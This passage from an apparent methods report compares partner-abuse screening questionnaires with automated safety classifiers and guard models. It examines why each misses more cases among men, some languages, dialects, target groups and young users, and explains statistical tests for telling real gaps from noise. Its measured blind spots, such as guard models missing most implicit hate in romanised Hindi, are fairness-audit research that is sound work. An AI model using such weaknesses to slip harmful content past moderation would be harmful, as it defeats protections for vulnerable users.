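Accuracy studies detect only part of this loss. They count a man as a missed case, which lowers the screen's measured sensitivity, only if he denies abuse on the screen but reports it on the reference standard. If he denies it on both, they count him as never abused. If men hide abuse from researchers as well as from nurses, the true sensitivity in men is lower than the published figure.

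### What clinicians record

A patient can disclose abuse and still leave with a negative result. VHA clinicians use the five-question version of HITS. Any yes makes the screen positive, but the clinician has to enter "positive" or "negative" by hand. Only a positive entry brings up three questions about the risk of being killed: whether the abuse has become more frequent or severe in the past six months, whether the partner has ever choked or strangled the patient, and whether the patient believes the partner may kill them.

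Portnoy and colleagues examined the records of 67,379 veterans at 131 medical centres who had said yes to at least one abuse question. Clinicians recorded 10,025 of the 51,862 men (19.3%) and 1,872 of the 15,517 women (12.1%) as negative. The difference remained after adjustment for race, marital status, disability, housing and the medical centre. The adjusted odds of getting the lethality questions were 42% higher for women. (The article's text calls women "106% more likely" to get them, a slip for a ratio of 1.06, or 6% more likely.)

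Some of these entries may have been reasonable. Portnoy and colleagues give the example of a patient whose partner shouts because the patient is hard of hearing. They also suggest that some men do not see non-physical acts as abuse and persuade the clinician to agree. Another possibility they raise is that some clinicians think of partner abuse as something that happens to women. The records contain no reasons, so nobody can tell how often each explanation applies.

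The Toronto results suggest another possibility, that men say yes to the question about screaming at lower levels of abuse, so more of their positive answers are mild ones that a clinician feels entitled to overrule. Breaking down the overruled answers by question would test this. If clinicians also overruled men more often on questions about physical violence, bias would be the more likely cause.

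A wrong entry can have serious consequences. Among the men who were asked the lethality questions, 13.3% said yes to at least one. If the same rate applied to the 10,025 men recorded as negative, about 1,300 of them would also have been at risk. The real number is probably lower, because clinicians are more likely to dismiss mild answers than serious ones.

### Which acts count as abuse

The CTS2, the reference standard in the Louisiana study, has assault questions about whether an act took place, whatever its effect, and a separate scale for injuries. Critics of the original Conflict Tactics Scale also object that it leaves out intent, such as whether an act was in self-defence. *Validity Concerns in the Measurement of Women's and Men's Report* (Follingstad and Rogers, 2013) lists self-defence and mild aggression among the acts that researchers disagree about counting.

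Counting trivial acts as abuse lowers a screen's apparent sensitivity. Suppose 20 men report some act on the CTS2. Ten have suffered abuse that a doctor would want to know about, and the screen flags seven of them. The other ten report a single shove or insult that did not trouble them, and the screen flags one. If all 20 men count as abused, the screen's measured sensitivity is 8 of 20, or 40%. If a stricter definition excludes the second group, the same answers give a sensitivity of 7 of 10, or 70%.

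A broad definition lowers sensitivity more in men than in women only if a larger share of the men's cases are trivial. The British cohort offers some evidence that this is so. Among those who reported any abuse, 89% of the women and 72% of the men also reported a negative effect such as fear, anger or sadness, so a definition that required one would remove 11% of the women's cases and 28% of the men's. The men were also more than three times as likely as the women to find the abuse funny.

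But a man who says that abuse had no effect on him may be playing it down. Yakubovich and colleagues themselves suggest that men may feel pressure to deny harm to seem strong. Abuse that a man plays down can still be dangerous. Hines and Douglas surveyed 302 men who had sought help after violence from a female partner. Of these, 78.5% had been injured in the past year, and 35.1% had suffered an injury that needed medical attention. These men had recognised that they needed help, so they do not represent abused men in general, but their injuries show that a rule which discards male cases unless the man reports distress could discard some very serious ones. In the VHA records, 702 men said that a partner had choked or strangled them.

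Small changes in the reference standard's wording can alter which sex appears to suffer more abuse. Hamby (2014), in *Measuring Intimate Partner Violence*, randomly assigned 238 students to answer either the usual CTS2 assault questions, which begin "My partner", or a version that began "Someone" and asked afterwards who had done it. Women reported higher rates of victimisation than men on the second version, and this pattern differed significantly from the standard version's. In a later sample of 1,000 people from a rural community, another rewording also found more female than male victims on every question.

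Mills and colleagues classified the Louisiana men as cases using population scores rather than a single act, so it is unclear how many of the men their screens missed had suffered only minor acts. Tests of safety classifiers have a similar weakness when experts disagree about which messages are harmful.

### Equal accuracy, unequal totals

Even if everyone agrees on who was abused, a screen can miss more cases in one group because more of that group's cases are mild. This is a difference in case mix. Suppose a screen catches 90% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones, in both groups:

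| | Severe cases flagged | Mild cases flagged | All cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 of 60 (90%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Group B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

The screen is equally likely to detect equally severe abuse in either group, but its sensitivity is 20 percentage points lower in group B because a smaller share of that group's cases are severe. The gap equals the difference between the groups in the share of severe cases (0.40) multiplied by the difference in sensitivity between severe and mild cases (0.50), which gives 0.20.

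Screens tend to catch severe cases more often than less severe ones. The Dutch addiction-clinic screen that Kraanen and colleagues tested caught all 33 victims of severe violence. Subtracting these from the totals shows that it caught only 34 of the other 49 victims (69%).

Abused women also seem to have suffered more severe abuse on average. In Toronto, 33% of heterosexual women and 31% of heterosexual men reported some abuse, but the women had experienced a wider range of abuse. Among patients who answered the VHA's lethality questions, 27.9% of women and 13.3% of men said yes to at least one. Strangulation accounts for much of the difference, as 11.3% of women and 1.7% of men reported it. In addition, 8.2% of women and 2.2% of men believed that their partner might kill them.

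The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a difference of this size could explain. If "severe" means a yes to any lethality question, the shares of severe cases differ by 14.6 percentage points. Even a screen that caught every severe case and no mild ones would be only 14.6 points less sensitive in men. With the sensitivities in the table, the gap would be about 7 points. The PVS was 19 to 30 points less sensitive among the Louisiana men than among the women in its original study. Case mix could explain part of these differences in sensitivity but probably not all of them, although the differences are very uncertain. All the veterans had already disclosed some abuse, and the difference in severity may be larger or smaller among people who had not.

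### Which losses a lower cut-off could recover

A lower cut-off helps patients who report some abuse but not enough to reach the usual score. A man who answers "rarely" on HITS when "sometimes" would be accurate loses a point each time. If many abused men do this, and men who have not been abused seldom score above the minimum, a cut-off a few points lower would catch many of the missed cases with few false positives. A lower cut-off also helps when a question works differently by sex and lowers men's totals.

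An abused man who answers "never" to every HITS question scores 4, the lowest possible total, so no usable cut-off will flag him, whether he is hiding the abuse or the questions leave out what happened to him. Identifying him requires different questions or a setting in which he is willing to disclose the abuse.

Lowering the cut-off also can't fix recording errors. The VHA already treats any yes as positive, the lowest cut-off its screen allows, yet clinicians recorded a negative result for almost one in five of the men who said yes. Having the computer calculate the result would prevent accidental errors, but clinicians would still need a way to note, for example, that a partner shouts because the patient is hard of hearing.

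If the missed cases are trivial acts that the reference standard counted as abuse, a lower cut-off would raise measured sensitivity by sending people to conversations they do not need. If the cases are mild but real, a lower cut-off for men could help, but the clinic would then follow up mild abuse in men that it would not follow up in women. To catch 70 of the 100 cases in group B, the screen would have to flag at least 50 of the 80 mild ones (63%), compared with 40% in group A. A clinic might accept that difference to reach more abused men.

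To choose between these remedies, a clinic would need to know how the missed men scored. A lower cut-off might have found the men whom HITS missed in Louisiana if most of them scored just below the existing one, but it would have found almost none if most scored 4, the lowest possible total. The sensitivities that Mills and colleagues reported don't show which was the case.

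## Which groups automated safety classifiers miss more often

Researchers who test a safety classifier can look up its output for every message it missed, whereas the Louisiana study does not report scores for the men its screening test missed. They can also change one word of a message and run the classifier again. With these methods, they have found very large gaps between some languages, and gaps of a few percentage points between dialects and between the groups that messages are about. Hardly anyone has measured whether classifiers miss more pleas for help from men than from women, or from teenagers than from adults.

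### Languages

In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on HateCheck and its multilingual version, public sets of test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked in eleven languages. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models: Qwen3Guard with 0.6 billion parameters, Qwen3Guard with 8 billion and PolyGuard with 7 billion.

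Each language had about 140 sentences of implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or open insults. Each also had at least 418 harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as ones that quote a hateful remark to object to it. False-alarm rates on these harmless sentences should be far higher than on everyday messages. The table gives the share of implicit hate that each system missed and, in brackets, the share of harmless sentences it flagged.

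| System | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 61% (53%) | 100% (4%) | 100% (0%) |
| Toxicity classifier | 42% (52%) | 52% (44%) | 19% (58%) |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15% (41%) | 50% (43%) | 72% (23%) |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 9% (26%) | 63% (29%) | 77% (20%) |
| PolyGuard | 1% (61%) | 16% (69%) | 40% (57%) |

Romanised Hindi is Hindi in Latin letters, as many people type it online. The word list's Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the usual script, so it matched none of the romanised text. The small Qwen3Guard missed 15% of implicit hate in English and 72% in romanised Hindi. The large version missed less than the small one in English but more in Hindi and Arabic.

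Almost all of the larger models' gains were in the other nine languages, where the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger models. In Arabic the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in romanised Hindi it stayed at 0.54, barely above chance. The large Qwen3Guard flagged 23% of the hateful Hindi sentences and 20% of the harmless ones, so a flag was weak evidence that a sentence was hateful.

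Native speakers could tell the same sentences apart, with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.92 in romanised Hindi and 0.86 in Arabic. Romanised Hindi also wasn't harder than English for every system. The toxicity classifier missed less in romanised Hindi and ranked the sentences somewhat better, with an AUC of 0.64 against 0.52 in English, although both figures are poor.

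All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they also missed a lot of hate in Hindi. An operator who checked only false alarms would have wrongly concluded that the models treated Hindi fairly. In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences than in any other language and missed more hate than in any language except Hindi.

All three authors have an interest in the subject through Tuteliq, a company that sells moderation software. Sabadin and Harding are founders and executives, and Kingston is an adviser. The paper argues that classifiers should look for harmful behaviour instead of harmful words, an approach that Tuteliq develops. However, the paper does not test any Tuteliq product, and the classifiers' outputs for every sentence are public.

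The guard models' developers built them to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy, not to moderate hate speech. This may explain why the models made so many errors overall, but it explains less well why one model missed 9% in English and 77% in Hindi. The sentences in different languages are not translations of each other, so some of the difference may come from how people wrote them. Each language has only about 20 templates for implicit hate, which makes the estimates less precise than 140 sentences would suggest. Even so, Sabadin and colleagues found the guard models' gaps too large for chance to explain.

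*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of unmatched sentences by translating the same requests into eight languages. Each request asked a chatbot to write an article about a false claim, with names from different countries filled in. There were about 84,000 requests per language. Llama Guard 3 flagged 43% of them in English, 38% in French and only 9% in Igbo, a Nigerian language. But it flagged 47% in Arabic and 50% in Urdu, more than in English.

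The high rate in Urdu is hard to interpret as better protection. Misinformation fits Llama Guard's categories poorly, and the test included no harmless requests, so the model may flag Urdu more readily regardless of content. The low rate in Igbo is clearer, because it means the model missed most of the harmful requests.

Some systems have no such gap. *SITO* (2026) tested Tuteliq's own commercial classifier on 2,332 synthetic messages about fraud, romance scams, gambling, bullying and similar harms. The classifier detected harm in Ukrainian and mixed Ukrainian at least as often as in English. Its sensitivity was lower on messages from a text generator the researchers had held back, so harm in real messages might be harder to detect.

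### Dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, audited filters that check a user's prompt before an image generator processes it. They had a language model rewrite 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts from standard American English into African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. They then ran each filter on all six versions of every prompt.

NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, flagged 16% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32% in African American English and 44% in Chicano English. It caught 72% of harmful prompts in standard English and 88% in African American English. Together, the two increases for African American English resemble the effect of a lower cut-off. In Jamaican English, the classifier flagged fewer harmless prompts than in standard English and caught slightly more harmful ones.

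LatentGuard, a second filter, caught 37% of harmful prompts in standard English and 52% in African American English. Flagging a harmful prompt is the correct result, though Kim and colleagues call the higher rate over-flagging. The filter did disadvantage speakers of African American English through false alarms, which rose from 4% in standard English to 8% in their dialect.

OpenAI's moderation model was the filter that missed more harmful prompts in dialect. It caught 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Indian English showed no clear change. The drop was larger in German, from 31.9% in the standard language to 24.1% in Bavarian. These gaps are small compared with the roughly 70% of harmful prompts the model missed in standard English. It may have missed so many because its categories do not cover everything the test counts as a risky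 image.

Any unfamiliar spelling might confuse a filter, so Kim and colleagues also added random typos to the standard prompts until the text's numerical representation had shifted as far as it did in the dialect version. The typos hardly changed NSFW-T's false-alarm rate, which suggests that features of the dialects cause its false alarms. Typos matched to Jamaican English lowered the sensitivity of OpenAI's model by 2.8 points. That is more than half of the 4.6-point loss, so much of the loss may come from unusual text in general.

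A retraining experiment suggests why harmless dialect prompts set off NSFW-T. When Kim and colleagues trained the same kind of model on standard English alone, its false-alarm rate in the dialects differed from its rate in standard English by 11.5 points on average. Training on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the difference. Sensitivity barely differed between dialects with either training set, so the experiment explains the extra false alarms but not OpenAI's extra misses.

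No native speakers checked the dialect prompts. Kim and colleagues had another model translate them back into standard English and found that the prompts had kept their meaning, but this does not show that anyone would write that way. If the rewriting exaggerated each dialect, the differences would be smaller for real users.

### People a message is about

A classifier can also apply different standards depending on which group a message insults. Wang and Song (2026) tested this in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* with 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful. Each template has seven versions that differ only in the group named: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims or immigrants. Four language models labelled every version as hateful or not and gave a short reason.

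For each group $g$, Wang and Song calculated the excess miss rate

$$\Delta_g=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\left(e_{tg}-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{h\neq g}e_{th}\right)$$

where $T$ is the set of hateful templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misses template $t$ when it is about group $g$, and 0 otherwise. A template that the model misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women. One that it misses for all seven groups adds nothing, because the sentence was equally hard whomever it was about.

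Hy4 Preview's miss rate for hateful sentences about women was 8.3 percentage points higher than its average for the other groups, or about 27 more missed sentences across 325 templates. The gap was 4.4 points in DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 in GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax M3.1 Flash missed only two hateful sentences about women.

All four models exceeded 0.95 balanced accuracy on the full test, so a buyer who looked only at that figure would have had no warning that a model missed more cases for women. Women are one of seven groups, and sensitivity counts for half of balanced accuracy, so removing all of Hy4's excess misses for women would raise its balanced accuracy on these templates by only about 0.6 percentage points.

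The models' explanations suggest that they used a narrower idea of hate when the target was women. When the speaker in one template said he could not stand "women like you", Hy4's explanation was that he was expressing personal dislike of one individual. With "trans people" in the same sentence, its explanation was that he was attacking a group. Wang and Song checked every template that a model had missed for women but caught for another group, and found this contrast in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4 and 9 of 16 for DeepSeek.

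Wang and Song acknowledge that a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. It may also be reasonable to treat some of these sentences differently, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a particular person, whereas someone who says "that Muslim" has usually chosen to mention religion. But Hy4 also missed a sentence calling women in general sickening, which can't be read as anger at one person, and it flagged the same sentence about every other group.

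Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the instructions. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic but does not mention immigration status. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points in Hy4 and 2.6 in DeepSeek, but these changes were small enough to be chance. The definition raised Hy4's excess for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and some of the reasons in Hy4's output mentioned the missing immigration status.

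Most of the apparent differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the sentence templates were the same. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. As with case mix in partner-abuse studies, one group got more of the hard cases.

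The study tested four models from Chinese companies on short artificial sentences in English, so the size of the gap could differ in other models and in real messages. Tests in 2021 showed that older classifiers also missed more abuse of women. The group that fares worst depends on the task. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found that chatbots' replies gave the weakest protection against attacks on disabled people, while Wang and Song found no clear excess of missed attacks on this group.

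### Men who describe abuse by a partner

The closest question to the one about the PVS and HITS is whether a model detects abuse less often when the victim is a man. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) rewrote 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum on Reddit to cover every combination of sexes for the poster and the partner. They then used four language models to classify whether each post described partner abuse. The table shows how often each model identified abuse, with the poster as the victim.

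| Model | Woman, male partner | Man, female partner | Man, male partner | Woman, female partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 16.2% | 12.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Grok 3 | 19.7% | 16.4% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.3% | 31.5% | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama 4 | 31.1% | 30.6% | 36.3% | 40.1% |

GPT flagged abuse in 77 of the 475 posts when a woman wrote about a man and in 58 when a man wrote about a woman. Grok's answers shifted almost as much, while Gemini's and Llama's changed by less than a percentage point. Prama and colleagues report a 9.5-point drop for Llama, but that figure compares men with female partners to women with female partners. Gemini's figures for the two same-sex pairings are identical on all ten of the study's questions, which looks like a copying error.

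The partner's sex seems to matter more than the victim's. In every model, men with male partners got at least as many yes answers as women with male partners. All four models gave significantly fewer yes answers for men with female partners than for men with male partners. Most abused men have female partners, so the practical result for them is the same as if their own sex made the difference.

Because no experts labelled the posts, these percentages don't measure sensitivity, and a lower rate for men could mean more missed abuse or fewer false alarms. A model might also have learned that the same shove is more dangerous from a man than from a woman, but the question was whether abuse was present, not how dangerous it was. The study shows that two of the four models treated the same story somewhat differently, but not how many abused men any of them would miss.

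Models may rarely miss partner abuse in either sex when a description spells it out. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* (Vowels, Vohra and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, both now old models, on detailed case descriptions written from the experiences of 180 people. Fifty of these people, including 14 men, had suffered partner abuse. Both models named the right kind of risk in all 180 cases.

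Even with a perfect result on 14 men, the true sensitivity could be as low as 78%, by the Wilson interval. The descriptions were also much easier to recognise as abuse than most real disclosures. They read like clinical notes, listing insults, isolation, injuries and control of money. A man first mentioning his partner to a chatbot may write only that she gets angry a lot. Because every description involved some serious risk, the test could not show whether the models would flag abuse where there was none.

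A classifier that catches abusive messages well can do much worse with messages that describe abuse. *SITO* found that Tuteliq's classifier caught 95% of perpetrators' messages but only 64% of third-party reports of ongoing harm. The researchers sent those reports without the settings that Tuteliq offers for them, so a customer who uses those settings might get better results.

### Users in distress, by sex and age

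No published study appears to give miss rates for a crisis or abuse-disclosure classifier separately for male and female users. The closest large study, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues, 2026), concerns emotions. It used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where users attach a mood such as "lonely" or "angry" to their posts. The study took the writer's own label as the reference standard and counted an error when a classifier labelled a negative post as positive or the reverse.

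Classifiers made significantly more such errors on men's posts in 115 of 144 combinations of classifier and mood, and on women's posts in none. In a separate count, classifiers also tended to wrongly label men's posts neutral more often than women's. The language models that Smirnov and colleagues tested also made more errors on men's posts.

In 48% of the combinations, the gap was large enough that a classifier would detect a mood over 10% more often in women than in men even if it were equally common in both. In the worst cases, the difference was about 50%. Loneliness was among the moods classifiers were most likely to miss in men, and anger was among the least affected.

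Human readers also misread men's emotions more often than women's. In a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, readers chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of those by men and 23.6% of those by women. Men may put less of the emotion into words, or readers may misjudge how men express it and pass the error on to classifiers through the labels used to train them. In either case, a test that relies on outside readers for its correct answers could hide part of the gap between men and women.

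These results make it plausible that crisis classifiers miss more suicidal men, which is worth testing. They do not show it, because someone can be lonely without being in danger.

Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, found little difference between groups in a test closer to a real crisis. They took 1,154 English posts by people who expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, added a line such as "I'm gay" or "I'm White" to the start, and had six language models reply. The share of replies that recognised the risk of suicide ranged from 50% to 98% across models, but within each model it differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities.

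The two studies do not contradict each other. Goel and colleagues did not compare men with women, and their method varies only the writer's stated identity. It can show whether a model reacts to the words "I'm gay" but not whether gay people describe despair in ways the model overlooks. *HALF* (2025) describes a similar test of suicide-risk detection with 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age. That test removes explicit clues to the writer's identity before adding new ones, so it cannot capture differences in how men and women write either.

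The evidence on age is just as indirect. *DistressBench* (2026) scored chatbots' replies to people in crisis and found averages of 0.707 for under-18s and 0.710 for adults. Only 2 of 25 models had a significant gap, and both did worse with minors by about 0.03. However, the tasks for minors differed in how they framed the situation, not in the help a minor would need, so a reply suited only to adults could still score well.

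Guard models can still do very badly on young people's chats. In *YouthSafe* (2025), an existing guard model had an F1 score of 0.18 for a category covering self-harm, grooming and mental health. A model trained on young people's conversations scored 0.66 but missed 41% of these cases, including some in which users mentioned past trauma without immediate danger. These scores cover only young people, so they cannot show how much of the problem is specific to age.

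### How far the comparison with partner-abuse screens holds

A questionnaire or classifier can miss cases in one group because it defines harm too narrowly, leaving out something that matters more for that group than for another. The PVS has no question about control or isolation, and Hy4 does not flag contempt for women if it looks like a personal quarrel.

The cause of a difference between groups is harder to identify with questionnaires than with classifiers. An abused man cannot answer HITS again as a woman with the same history, so studies of patients have to compare different people, who suffered different abuse and may be more or less willing to talk about it. Wang and Song compared versions of the same sentence that differed by one word, so none of those differences can explain their result. The 8-point excess they found across 325 templates is therefore firmer evidence than the 19-point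 difference between the PVS results for 11 assaulted men in Louisiana and 62 abused women in another study.

Changing a word works only when the text mentions the group. To find out whether a classifier misses more suicidal men than suicidal women, researchers need messages written by men and women. But the men's messages may describe milder or more severe crises than the women's, and the experts who label them may misread men more often. Having a model rewrite a message in the style of another group, as Kim and colleagues did with dialects, avoids some of these problems but makes the result depend on how good the imitation is. Test sets also leave out men who never tell a chatbot about their partners, just as accuracy studies overlook men who hide abuse from researchers.

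Results for classifiers also go out of date much faster than those for questionnaires. The PVS has had the same three questions since 1997, but moving from the small Qwen3Guard to the large one reduced misses in English and increased them in Arabic. Even when the version stayed the same, Tuteliq's classifier changed its decision on 3.2% of messages in repeated runs. An operator who has measured a gap between groups needs to measure it again whenever the model changes.

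## How to tell a real gap from noise or bad labels

A classifier that misses 6% of harmful messages in one language and 15% in another may be equally good at detecting them in both. If an operator tests ten languages with 100 harmful messages each, chance alone typically produces a difference that large between the lowest and highest miss rates. Wrong labels can also create a gap, and a real gap can go unnoticed if nobody reviews the messages the classifier missed.

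### The comparison step by step

1. Choose the groups, and the kind of error that matters, before looking at any results.
2. Collect confirmed cases and confirmed non-cases in every group, with the same reference standard for all.
3. Fix one cut-off, chosen on other data, and apply it to every group.
4. Count the misses among the cases and the false alarms among the non-cases, and give each rate with its number of cases and a Wilson interval.
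5. Compare the groups' AUCs, to see whether the scores separate cases from non-cases equally well in each.

An analyst who checks twenty groups for gaps at the 5% significance level will wrongly flag one on average when all twenty are in fact served equally well. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes a common remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flags that are false. The analyst ranks the groups' p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank $k$ at which the p-value is at most $0.05\,k/20$, and flags the groups up to that rank. If only one group stands out, it is flagged only if its p-value is 0.0025 or less.

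The number of true cases in the smallest group limits how small a gap a comparison can reliably detect, however many people took the test. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, audited models that predicted 16 diseases in synthetic patient records. The average gap between racial groups was 27 points, but the smallest group had only about nine true cases, and the gap was statistically significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases. A smaller gap of 19 points, between patients with and without secure access to food, was significant for all 16 because the smaller group had about 123 true cases. The gap between age groups was 11 points and never significant, but the audit could not reliably detect an age gap below 33 points.

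For two groups with $n_1$ and $n_2$ true cases and a pooled sensitivity of $p$, the smallest gap that a study has an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% level is roughly

$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_1}+\frac{p(1-p)}{n_2}}$$

With the PVS results for 11 assaulted men and 62 abused women, this comes to about 45 points, more than twice the observed difference of 19.

### The gap that chance produces

Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which every group had the same true error rate of 10%, and recorded the average difference between the best and worst group. This is the equal-service gap, in percentage points:

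| Groups compared | 100 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A short calculation gives nearly the same numbers. With 100 cases per group, the standard error of each group's rate is $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/100}$, or 3 points. Two random draws from a normal distribution lie 1.13 standard deviations apart on average, which gives a gap of 3.4 points between two groups. The highest and lowest of ten draws lie 3.08 standard deviations apart on average, which gives a gap of 9.2 points. The gap grows with the number of groups because there are more chances for an extreme result. Halving it takes four times as many cases per group.

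Analysts usually use the bootstrap to put an interval around a statistic like this. They draw new samples, with replacement, from each group's own results, recalculate the gap each time and keep the middle 95% of the values. This fails for a best-to-worst gap because the highest rate minus the lowest can never be negative, so the interval sits above zero even when the groups are equal. Resampling also adds noise to rates that noise has already spread apart, which widens the gaps further. In simulations with ten groups, Sabadin and colleagues found that the bootstrap interval never contained a true gap of zero, and contained a true gap of 10 points only 64 to 76% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

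A permutation test avoids both problems. The analyst pools the confirmed cases from all groups, each marked "caught" or "missed", and shuffles the marks, so that every group keeps its number of cases but gets random outcomes. Repeating this thousands of times shows what gaps arise by chance when group membership makes no difference. The average of these gaps is the equal-service gap, and the p-value is the share of them at least as large as the observed gap.

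A permutation test of miss rates should shuffle group labels among the true cases only. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated two groups of 200 people with identical miss rates of 10%. True cases made up 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Shuffling everyone produced a "significant" difference 12% of the time instead of 5%. The second group had only about 40 true cases, so its miss rate was very noisy, but each shuffle gave both groups about 100, which made chance differences look smaller than they were. Dividing the difference by its standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle, lowered the false-alarm rate to 4.9%. A permutation test of AUCs needs the same adjustment.

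In the eleven-language test of hate-speech detection, the large Qwen3Guard flagged between 20% and 31% of harmless sentences, depending on the language. Chance could explain that 11.2-point gap without any unequal treatment, since the shuffles produced an average gap of 11.6 points. But the gap between languages in the share of hateful sentences the model missed was 68.6 points, against 23.5 expected by chance, and almost no shuffle came close.

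A model tends to catch or miss sentences from the same template together, so Sabadin and colleagues shuffled whole templates. This raised the gap in missed hate expected by chance to about 1.7 times what it would be if the sentences were independent. The roughly 140 sentences per language therefore gave only about as much information as 50 independent ones ($140/1.7^2\approx48$).

A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but a difference in case mix between the groups can also produce a small p-value. If experts have graded the cases by severity, the analyst can shuffle the group labels within each grade to test whether the screening tool misses equally severe cases more often in one group.

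### How many cases a test needs

If the baseline error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. Sabadin and colleagues found that these figures are nearly the same for five groups as for twenty. But the operator needs that many cases for each kind of harm and each kind of error it wants to compare.

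The number of cases needed also depends on the baseline miss rate, because rates near one half are noisier than rates near 10%. The PVS missed about 35% of abused women, so detecting a 10-point difference between groups would take roughly 400 cases in each. In the Louisiana emergency department, about one man in five had been physically assaulted by a partner, so finding 400 cases would mean testing about 2,000 men. The study recruited 53 men in six weeks, and at that pace recruitment would take more than four years.

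When there are many groups, the spread of all their rates is a steadier measure than the distance between the two extremes. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that noise inflates the spread as well, but by an amount that an analyst can calculate and subtract. If $Y_k$ is the observed rate in group $k$, $n_k$ its number of cases and $K$ the number of groups, the corrected variance is

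$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k (Y_k-\bar Y)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}$$

Suppose ten groups of 100 cases each have miss rates around 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points between groups. The observed variance is 25, and sampling noise accounts for about 9 of that. The remaining 16 corresponds to a true standard deviation of about 4 points. If the observed standard deviation had been 3 points, noise would account for all of the variance.

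An interval for this quantity needs a second correction. Each bootstrap sample contains noise from both the original data and the resampling, so Lum and colleagues subtract almost twice as much from its estimate as they do from the original one. In their simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, 95% intervals based on the uncorrected variance never contained the true value, while the double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, the uncorrected intervals contained it 10 to 15% of the time and the double-corrected ones 93 to 95%.

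The correction can reverse a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict income from American census records and compared its sensitivity across racial and age groups, some very small. The uncorrected intervals for the variance between groups excluded zero, which an auditor would have read as firm evidence of unequal sensitivity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The variance also doesn't identify the worst-served group, so an operator still needs that group's miss rate and its interval.

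A non-significant result in a small group is easy to mistake for evidence that there is no gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports simulations in which the same planted gap was detectable in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 members and in about 95% when it had 120. It recommends calling such a group "unresolved" and then collecting more data, pooling similar groups or examining how the decision procedure works. For the PVS, examining the procedure means reading its questions, which don't cover control or isolation.

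### Misses that nobody reviews

Moderators mostly review messages that a classifier has flagged, so they learn how many flags were right but not how many harmful messages got through. Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links it to what machine-learning researchers call selective labels. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only people with a positive result get the definitive test, sensitivity looks too high and specificity too low.

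Suppose a platform receives 100,000 messages in each of two languages, and 1,000 in each are harmful:

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, harmful | 800 | 400 |
| Flagged, harmless | 200 | 100 |
| Not flagged, harmful | 200 | 600 |
| Not flagged, harmless | 98,800 | 98,900 |

Reviewers who see only the flagged messages find 80% precision in both languages, so they miss that the classifier catches 80% of the harmful messages in language A but only 40% in language B.

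A random audit of unflagged messages reveals the difference. If reviewers read 2,000 from each language, they should find about 4 harmful ones in A and 12 in B. Each stands for all the unflagged messages that the audit did not reach, so

$$\text{sensitivity}\approx\frac{F}{F+U\,m/a}$$

where $F$ is the number of harmful messages flagged, $U$ the number of unflagged messages, $a$ the number audited and $m$ the misses found. For A this gives $800/(800+99{,}000\times4/2{,}000)$, or 80%, and for B it gives 40%.

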